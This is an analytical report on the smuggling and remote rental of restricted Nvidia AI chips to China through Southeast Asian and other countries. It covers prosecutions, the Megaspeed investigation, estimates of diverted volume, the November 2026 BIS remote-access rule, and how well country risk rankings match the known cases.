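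A smaller case shows how one group can use several routes. Four men allegedly shipped Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that officers stopped two other attempts, one with ten supercomputers containing H100s and one with 50 H200s (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* puts the value at about $3.89 million, roughly 1% of the Earthmade case.

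Thailand also appears in a case where chips may never have been shipped. In October 2023 a man who claimed to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian supplier, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors say 600 of them contained a controlled chip and the real destination was China. But Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no chips from it (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The case is evidence that smugglers thought a Thai buyer would look plausible, but not that they got chips through Thailand.

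Other smugglers allegedly did not route chips through a third country. In a Texas case, the US Department of Justice says that the company Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, and that the chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations. An unlicensed shipment to Hong Kong is a violation even if the chips go no further. The Wire China reports that the ring exported or tried to export goods worth at least $160 million. One man has pleaded guilty and two have pleaded not guilty. On the day it revealed the case, the US government also announced that it would allow one chip model to be sold to China, and many of the chips in the case were that model.

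Chips may also be diverted through the United States itself. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation, which reported that some companies in the United States with Chinese owners sold or leased advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Sales within the United States would not appear in any country's import statistics. The reported sales and leases to Southeast Asia do not establish that the chips ended up in China.

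### Cases that began in Asia

Taiwan brought its first known prosecution for smuggling AI chips in August 2026. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report, says the nine defendants include a senior Nvidia manager and two senior employees of Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group used a Taiwanese company as the supposed end user for 130 servers. In early 2026, 74 of these servers, containing Nvidia's B300 chips, went to two Chinese customers. Of the 74, 40 went partly directly and partly through Indonesia, and 34 went through Indonesia and Japan. The authorities seized the other 56 servers before they could leave for Japan.

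The direct shipment suggests that these smugglers did not always need a third country. Once they had an approved buyer in Taiwan, they could allegedly send servers across the strait in that buyer's name. The AI Diffusion Rule treated both Japan and Taiwan as exempt allies. In the prosecutors' account, the obstacle was an inspection of the buyer's premises, which Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary requires for orders of eight or more servers. According to the indictment, insiders at Nvidia and Super Micro misled the colleagues who carried it out. Prosecutors want the Nvidia manager sentenced to five years for forgery and breach of trust, but they do not accuse either company of wrongdoing.

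Singapore's main case has grown to five individuals and six companies since the first fraud charges in February 2025. In July, prosecutors charged Aperia International and three other firms with making false claims when they bought servers. The newest defendant faces 41 charges over 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, prosecutors accuse him of having reason to believe the servers were linked to Aperia's alleged crimes.

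Epoch counts Aperia as a diversion case with about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million. But Singapore's charges concern dishonesty and the proceeds of crime, and its authorities have not found that the servers reached China. The number of chips is also uncertain. At eight chips each, the 917 servers would hold about 7,300, though Epoch may be counting other purchases as well.

Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers on 5 June 2026 and another 30 on 15 October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values the June servers at about $13 million and the October servers at about $12 million. The October servers were travelling from one Asian country to another. Customs has not named either country or the type of chip, though China is the obvious guess for the destination.

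Customs links at least five cases to the same network and values them at over $25 million in total. The two airport seizures account for almost all of that, so either the others were small or customs has not put a value on them.

### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese financial documents for a GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia server rack with 72 Blackwell chips, at a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, checked the numbers and traced the equipment to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. In most other cases, investigators know where the chips started and have to infer where they ended up.

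Gigabyte says it shipped the rack in late 2025 as a sample, with all the required permits and the customer's signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post). The manufacturer's paperwork could therefore have been in order when it shipped the rack. Gigabyte does not know how the rack got to Shanghai. It later made a few more small shipments to the same customer, and says it will stop if the customer broke the agreement. At least one such rack appears to have reached Shanghai, although Nvidia's chief executive had argued that their size and weight would make them hard to smuggle.

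The evidence for a link with Malaysia is unusually good because the manufacturer matched serial numbers at both ends. It is much less clear who moved the rack. The data centre has links to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation. But *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* points out that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. According to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*, Gigabyte says the Malaysian buyer is not one of the Megaspeed-related companies that the United States has blacklisted.

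The rack may be part of a much larger collection. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to the former executive had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise finance. Much of the equipment was listed at the same data centre, but it may not all be there, and the total may include hardware that China can buy legally.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, and became a large buyer of Nvidia hardware within about two years. It has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and an Indonesian one that imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, according to shipping records that Reuters reviewed.

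There are two separate claims about how many chips went missing, and they fit together badly.

According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, most of them probably Blackwells. Some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Import records could also count a server twice if the company moved it between subsidiaries in different countries. Epoch's range for how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China therefore starts at zero.

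In the second and larger claim, The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It also linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, according to Outlook India.

Megaspeed could not have supplied 240,000 chips if it had imported only 136,000. Either the network had other sources, Bloomberg's count of imports is far too low, or the larger figure is wrong. The types of chip also differ, since The Information describes H100s, H200s and some A100s, which predate Blackwell. The two reports may largely concern different chips, in which case it would be reasonable to add their counts together. If they concern the same chips, at least one report has the details wrong.

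Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to fully inventory its chips and assess its compliance. It did not disclose how many chips it owns. An inventory that matched serial numbers with import records could settle the question of the missing 50,000 chips, but only if the company published the results or let BIS check them. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left his country.

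The US authorities moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The dates of the Indonesian shipping records suggest that companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips may have kept sending hardware. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

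Before blacklisting Megaspeed, the US had not added any company to its Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). An analyst who measured diversion by Entity List additions would have recorded no new cases in any country for 13 months.

The November listing covers seven companies: Megaspeed International, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). Press reports place them in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, though "PT" usually denotes an Indonesian company. Apex is a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Megaspeed had rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, which is different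 from moving chips to China.

BIS's stated reason was a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to the filing quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This wording covers even a company that has not diverted any chips. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed.

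BIS presumes denial when suppliers apply for licences to serve the seven companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that the listing lacks a footnote BIS had used for Chinese companies. The footnote extends US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide, so the missing footnote should matter mainly for less powerful ones.

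### The case record

The table combines these cases. "Charged" means that prosecutors have made an accusation and no court has ruled on it.

| Date | Goods and value | Origin | Transit | Destination | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Earthmade: servers with A100s and H100s, over $300 million | United States | Malaysia, Singapore | China | Charged | US Department of Justice |
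| October 2023 | 750 servers ordered, about $170 million | United States | Thailand, on paper | China, intended | Charged; Nvidia says it supplied no chips | US Department of Justice, CRN |
| Plea in October 2025 | Hao Global: H100s and H200s, at least $160 million including attempts | United States | None named | China, Hong Kong and others | One guilty plea, two not guilty | US Department of Justice, The Wire China |
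| 2024–25 | Super Micro servers: $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | United States | Taiwan, unnamed countries in Southeast Asia | China | One guilty plea, one not guilty, one fugitive | WTOP News, The Vanguard USA |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 A100s; $3.89 million for the whole operation | United States | Malaysia, Thailand | China | Charged | Fortune, Tom's Hardware |
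| May 2024 to February 2025 | 917 servers | Not published | Singapore | Not established | Charged | Tom's Hardware |
| Not published | Network linked to Megaspeed: 240,000 chips, at least $7.5 billion | Not published | Singapore, Malaysia | China | Alleged; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing | Outlook India |
| Late 2025 | One GB300 rack with 72 chips | Taiwan | Malaysia | China | Manufacturer confirms delivery to Malaysia | The Straits Times |
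| Early 2026 | 74 B300 servers shipped, 56 more stopped | Taiwan | Japan, Indonesia; some direct | China | Charged; 56 seized | The Business Times |
| 5 June 2026 | 72 servers, about $13 million | Not published | Malaysia | Not published | Seized | Tom's Hardware |
| 15 October 2026 | 30 servers, about $12 million | Unnamed Asian country | Malaysia | Unnamed Asian country | Seized | Tom's Hardware |

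Malaysia appears in six of the 11 rows, Singapore in three and Thailand in two. These numbers depend on what counts as a case. For example, the suspected network behind the Malaysian airport seizures could be entered as one case, two or five.

Counting by value is no easier. The unnamed buyer of Super Micro's servers ordered about eight times as much as Earthmade allegedly smuggled. If the buyer is in Thailand, Thailand is well ahead of Malaysia by the value of goods in criminal charges, but if it is in Malaysia, Malaysia's lead is very large. The unverified claim of $7.5 billion exceeds all the other values in the table combined, so a total for Singapore or Malaysia depends mostly on whether the compiler accepts it.

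The transit column also combines countries that played different roles. Earthmade's servers physically went to Kuala Lumpur. The 750 servers had a Thai buyer only on paper. The companies in Singapore's case are Singaporean, but the charges do not establish where the servers are. A customs service could have stopped Earthmade's shipment, while in the other two cases the main opportunity was for a supplier to check its customer.

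The table does not include India, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates. It also omits Vietnam, despite the Wall Street Journal's report about Blackwell chips, so a country's absence from the table is weak evidence that it has had no diversion.

The record is also out of date by the time it becomes public. American prosecutors announced the Alabama case about ten months after the last completed shipment. They took more than two years to bring charges over the Thai order, and about as long over the Earthmade shipments. Most US cases therefore show routes used from 2023 to 2025. The Taiwanese indictment and the Malaysian seizures are the main evidence about 2026, partly because officers there caught goods before they left.

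### How many chips reached China in total?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

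CNAS based its model on the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal and vendors can advertise. Journalists had counted dozens of these vendors. The model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch later used this approach for half of its own estimate, with 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the total to about 144,000. The result depends heavily on the number of chips sold per vendor, since the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom.

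For the other half, Epoch added up the diversion allegations from 2024 and 2025, reduced the total to account for chips that may never have reached China, and then raised it to account for undetected cases. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

The allegations come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the detection rate matters. Suppose that half of these chips reached China:

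| Share of diversion detected | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 176,000 |
| 25% | about 564,000 |
| 10% | about 1.4 million |

Epoch's full simulation for this half gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its central detection rate of about 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips. The report gives the upper end of the detection range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote.

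Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total: Super Micro's servers, with 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips, with 111,000. If the Megaspeed chips were found in a warehouse, the total would fall to 171,000. Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, before the Earthmade charges, and did not include the 240,000 chips reported by The Information. Earthmade's roughly 8,500 would add about 3%. The Information's figure could nearly double the total, if it is true and does not overlap with the other cases.

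Epoch combined the two halves and reached a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Its report also compares the main estimates, including one by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets contain 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
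| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that a larger share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS vendor model, so an error in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would affect all three.

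Epoch's combined range is also narrower than the range for either half. Averaging two estimates narrows the range when their errors are independent, because a high error in one tends to offset a low error in the other. But these errors may be related, since five of the smaller cases are in both halves and journalists may also miss smuggling channels that prosecutors miss.

None of these estimates divides the total among transit countries, but Malaysia has a separate estimate based on trade statistics. An analysis from September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. At the prices in its Super Micro estimate, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents,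 or a quarter of its median estimate for all smuggling to China.

Smuggling should produce a gap in this direction, because the exporter has a strong motive to hide the servers from Malaysian customs, while the importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs, since China does not enforce the US controls. Freight and insurance could not plausibly explain a sixfold difference. Part of it might be explained by how the two countries record trade, because China generally records where goods were made and Malaysia records where it sends them. If a factory in Malaysia sold ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, who then sold them to China, China would record them as imports from Malaysia and Malaysia would record them as exports to Singapore.

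## Where have Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad?

Chips rented abroad stay in the country that imported them, so renting leaves hardly any of the traces that smuggling does, such as seized servers, mismatched trade figures and chip serial numbers found in Shanghai. A company in Beijing can upload its code and training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the trained weights.

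That file is easy to move. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Reuters article *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, by Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send across a border in about 75 minutes.

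Checking where chips are would not reveal that a Chinese company is renting them. A map of chip shipments would correctly show the servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia and staying there, and American officials on a post-shipment visit would find every chip in its rack. Power consumption checks can expose a tenant whose chips have gone missing, but they can't identify who is using the chips, because a chip draws as much power for a Chinese company as for a Malaysian bank.

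### When did renting become an export?

For years, BIS held that US export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through grid or cloud computing. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software, so a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

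Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, says the Commerce Department considered controlling computing power in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it had no authority to do so.

Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reports that in October 2023 BIS required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "to or for any company" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The later dispute is mostly about the word "for". If a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H100s and rents them all to a company in Beijing, the chips are for the operator on a narrow reading, because it owns them and can find another tenant next year, but for the Beijing company on a wide reading, because the operator would not have bought them without that customer.

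National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service. In practice, the rule seems to have been read narrowly, so companies that could not buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as demand inside China fell.

BIS's January 2026 policy on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, required licensed buyers in China to screen their customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. US law did not clearly impose the same screening duty on data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

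### What the Remote Access Rule covers

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability. It takes few current chips to reach this threshold, which National Law Review calculates as 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or four GB300 racks of 72 chips each. Three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, just under the threshold. The total includes every customer from those countries, so five Chinese tenants with one rack each would put a data centre well over it.

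**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole", even if the link is purely digital. But the text does not rule out a customer renting 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators. That customer could run ten separate jobs, or answer users' questions with a finished model. It would struggle to train one very large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites to do that would arguably make them count as linked.

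Access through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review. If a Singapore cloud company rents a thousand H100s in Thailand and sublets them to a firm in Beijing, the Thai data centre is over the threshold even though its only customer is Singaporean. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries. The rule would therefore still apply if the Singapore company trained the model itself and sold it to the Beijing firm.

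**Existing providers.** Data centres that already had such customers on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 (90 days) to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale considers this part of the rule poorly drafted because it does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. It also covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power without defining "significant", though BIS apparently means the 12 million threshold.

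**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for a system that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be designed and used only for that purpose. A video company that also trained a chatbot on the chips it rented to rank clips would lose the exemption. BIS would probably struggle to detect this, because the same chips can do both jobs and the report comes from the exporter rather than from someone monitoring the workload.

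American ownership helps with the separate licence for the five listed countries, but not with this one. Amazon would need a licence to rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies from its own Malaysian data centre.

The worldwide control also has a large exception for data centres in the United States. National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover them, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A company in Shanghai could in principle rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia under this rule, but the same contract in Japan would need a licence.

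### Did BIS have the authority, and since when?

BIS's case is strongest for new sales. US export law has long restricted sales to buyers who the seller knows will use the goods for a forbidden purpose, and a licence requirement for chips going to a data centre with Chinese tenants looks like a similar restriction. BIS can argue that it is controlling the sale of the chip rather than the service of renting it out.

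The legal case for control is weaker when the chips are already installed. Suppose a Japanese company lawfully bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and signs a Chinese tenant in 2027. The chips don't move, and the contract may have no American party. BIS calls the new tenancy an in-country transfer, which the regulations define to include a change of end use. But BIS advised for years that the regulations did not cover renting out remote access to chips, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a change of end use. Legal 500 describes the new rule as narrowing that advice without overturning it, since small rentals remain outside the new control.

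The dispute over past rentals is sharper because people could face penalties for them. BIS now says that since 2023, chips have counted as "for" a Chinese company if it bought them or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban. Legal 500 says that US controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* also says that they had not been illegal.

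BIS would presumably reply that it is interpreting an old rule, not backdating a new one. Its support for a bill to give it power over cloud computing weakens that argument, though the bill might still have been useful for reaching tenants with less than half of a site. No court has ruled on the question. The table shows how much the answer matters for a data centre in a third country with one Chinese customer that does not run a recommender system.

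| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026, as most of the industry read the rules | Before 19 November 2026, as BIS now reads them | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company buys the chips itself | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Rents 60% of a site, 20 million TPP | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Rents 30% of a site, 20 million TPP | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |
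| Rents 60% of a site, 5 million TPP | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed, on BIS's reading |
| Rents 30% of a site, 5 million TPP | No licence | No licence | No licence under the data-centre control |

A cloud partner can comply with Nvidia's 49% cap on Chinese business and still breach BIS's 50% test. The cap applies to the partner's whole business, whereas BIS looks at one customer's share of one data centre. For example, an operator with 10,000 chips could rent all 2,000 chips at a small site to one Chinese company and have no other Chinese customers. Only 20% of its capacity would be in Chinese use, which is within Nvidia's limit, but on BIS's reading the small site would have been in breach since 2023.

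### Malaysia

Malaysia is probably the largest of these rental markets, though the main evidence is the anonymous industry estimate in The Straits Times that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If a fifth of that half powered AI chips, Chinese customers could use about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the new threshold.

The one-fifth is a guess, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, that would still leave 10,000 H100s, more than were involved in most smuggling cases prosecutors have brought.

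Most of this rental was probably lawful at the time under the industry's interpretation of the rules. Under BIS's interpretation, it was lawful only where no Chinese company had more than half of a site. The estimate doesn't break the rental down by tenant, so we can't tell from it how much met that condition.

### Thailand and Kimi K3

The most specific official claim about rented chips came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes his X post of 22 July 2026, in which he said that Moonshot had bought or otherwise obtained servers with GB300 chips and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

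People have since repeated this as a statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Fedasiuk, for example, told Hindustan Times that Thailand hosted the servers Moonshot used to train K3, "as the White House stated". Kratsios mentioned K3 in a separate accusation, that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model (training K3 on Fable's answers). He said only that Moonshot had used the chips in Thailand, "likely" to train models, and did not say which models. K3 may well have been trained there, but his post doesn't establish that.

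The sentence about Thailand also didn't include the number of chips, a date or the name of the data centre. It could describe four GB300 racks or four hundred, but only four hundred would make Thailand an important part of a frontier training run.

Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", but the remarks that Chiacu and colleagues quote are about intellectual property and China's own AI achievements, not servers in Thailand. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist.

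Stan's article *White House* (2026), for the news site The Next Web, presents the accusation against Moonshot as a breach of US export rules, and mentions a May 2026 memo reaffirming the ban on sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers without a licence, it broke the rules wherever the servers were, because it is a Chinese company. If it rented time on a Thai operator's servers, whether that was legal depends on how the disputed 2023 wording is read and on how much of the site Moonshot used. Kratsios's sentence combines acquiring servers with accessing chips, and it isn't clear whether Moonshot owned the chips in Thailand.

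Data-centre investors in Thailand were already worried about rental when the new rule came out. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) says the rule could affect the country's planned projects through its restrictions on providing computing capacity to Chinese companies.

### Indonesia, Singapore and other places

The evidence for Indonesia and Singapore is more general. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, described a "shadow trade" in which Chinese AI developers used American chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. She called it a grey area but "technically legal", CNA reports. Her view of the law is more credible because she favours closing the gap. However, she did not say how much of the trade was in each country, which makes her account less useful for a ranking.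 A&O Shearman similarly mentions rented capacity in "certain Southeast Asian jurisdictions".

Fedasiuk says Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. That share reflects billing addresses, so it is weak evidence of either chip rental or smuggling.

Some Chinese companies may be able to rent restricted chips without going abroad. In November 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to documents obtained by Bloomberg, Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips and about 13.8 million TPP, slightly more than the threshold for a foreign data centre. The restricted hardware itself would have crossed the border, so a country index should count it as diversion through whichever country the servers came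 from.

Other claims cannot be linked to a country. In February a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, but the account by Chiacu and colleagues gives no location for the chips.

| Country | Evidence of use by Chinese companies | Lawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Anonymous industry estimate: half of 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market | Yes, as the industry read the rules; on BIS's reading, not where one Chinese company used more than half of a site |
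| Thailand | White House official: Moonshot "accessed GB300s" | Unclear; depends on who bought the chips and how much of the site Moonshot used |
| Indonesia, Singapore | General statement by a former US official | "Technically legal", in her words |
| China | Documents on 32 rented B300 servers, which Moonshot disputes | Sending the chips to China without a licence was illegal |

### What happens to a country's score

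A state can have excellent customs officers and still supply a great deal of computing power to companies that may not buy the chips. Two invented countries show how large the difference can be:

| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips installed or passing through | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Diverted to barred buyers | 500 (0.5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Rented to barred companies | 30,000 (30%) | None |

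Q is a greater risk than P on diversion alone, both in the number of chips diverted and in the share. If rented chips are also counted, barred companies have access to 30,500 chips through P and 1,000 through Q.

It is debatable whether a rented chip should count as much as a smuggled one. The owner can end a rental, and BIS can put pressure on the owner by refusing it new chips, but nobody can switch off a server that has been smuggled into China. If a smuggled chip works for four years and a rental lasts one, P supplies 32,000 chip-years and Q 4,000, so the gap shrinks from about thirtyfold to eightfold. A Chinese military laboratory might also hesitate to run secret work on a foreign company's machines. These are decent reasons to give rental a lower weight in an index of military risk.

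They matter much less if the concern is a single large training run, because three months of access may be enough to finish the model, and the company keeps the weights after the contract ends.

Rental can also make a country's controls on smuggling look more effective than they are. National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China while renting them nearby was apparently lawful. The cheaper and safer it was to rent in a country, the less reason its Chinese customers had to smuggle, so a low number of seizures could reflect a thriving rental market rather than effective enforcement. Smuggling could then increase in 2027 even if enforcement had not become any worse.

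An index could avoid some of this by reporting diversion and rental in separate columns. The rental column would include some surprising countries, because operators can import chips most freely into the countries that Washington trusts most. It would have to include the United States, which has more AI chips than any other country and whose data centres the new control does not cover.

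## Do the rankings match the known cases?

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Japan and Taiwan each appear as a transit or host point for AI chips in a criminal charge, an official seizure or an official finding. They are the case countries in a simple test of three rankings: the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Peddling Peril Index (PPI) for 2023/2024, and the five countries that BIS listed in November 2026.

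Some of the exclusions are debatable. Vietnam is excluded because only press reports connect it with diverted chips. Hong Kong is a destination in the Texas charges, but it is excluded because BIS treats it as part of China. The United States is excluded because many of the diverted servers started there.

The test uses both the share of countries with a known case that the ranking flagged and the share of flagged countries that have a known case. The second share is needed because a ranking could flag every country with a known case by flagging the whole world. A country counts as flagged under the AI Diffusion Rule if it was in the capped middle tier, and under the PPI if it scored below the pass mark for its tier (two-thirds of the points in Tier One, half in the other two).

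| Ranking | Countries flagged | Case countries flagged | Flagged countries with a case | Case countries a random pick of the same size would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, middle tier | 153 of 171 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 153 (2.6%) | 5.4 |
| PPI 2023/2024, below the pass mark | 133 of 200 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 133 (1.5%) | 4.0 |
| Five listed countries | 5 of 171 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0.2 |

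The 171 countries are the 153 in the middle tier and the 18 exempt allies. They exclude the United States and the barred destinations. The PPI's 200 include nearly all of those excluded countries, but without them, the share of its flagged countries that have a known case would remain below 2%.

These results are very rough. A single Taiwanese indictment put both Indonesia and Japan among the case countries. Without it, the middle tier and the five-country list would each have flagged three of four case countries, and the PPI one of four. The largest prosecution could also change the numbers, because the home country of Super Micro's Southeast Asian buyer is not public. If that company were Vietnamese, the middle tier would have flagged five of seven case countries, the list four and the PPI three.

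The six countries aren't a random sample of all transit countries. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 78% for the PPI's 33%, and about 22% to 96% for the 67% that the other two share.

### A tier with Switzerland in it

All five countries that BIS now lists were in the middle tier in January 2025, as were Switzerland and Poland. The tier included four of the six case countries because it contained 153 of the 171 countries. This is slightly worse than chance, since 153 countries picked at random would include more than five of the six on average.

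The two it missed, Japan and Taiwan, are on the list of exempt allies that Mondaq reproduces. Two of the 18 allies (11%) have a case, compared with 2.6% of the 153 countries in the middle tier, which BIS capped. This doesn't show that allies are riskier, because Japan and Taiwan handle enormous numbers of servers, while the middle tier included dozens of countries, such as Tuvalu and Kiribati, with few or no AI chips. If only 40 of the 153 traded these chips in significant numbers, the case rate among those 40 would be 10%, about the same as the allies'.

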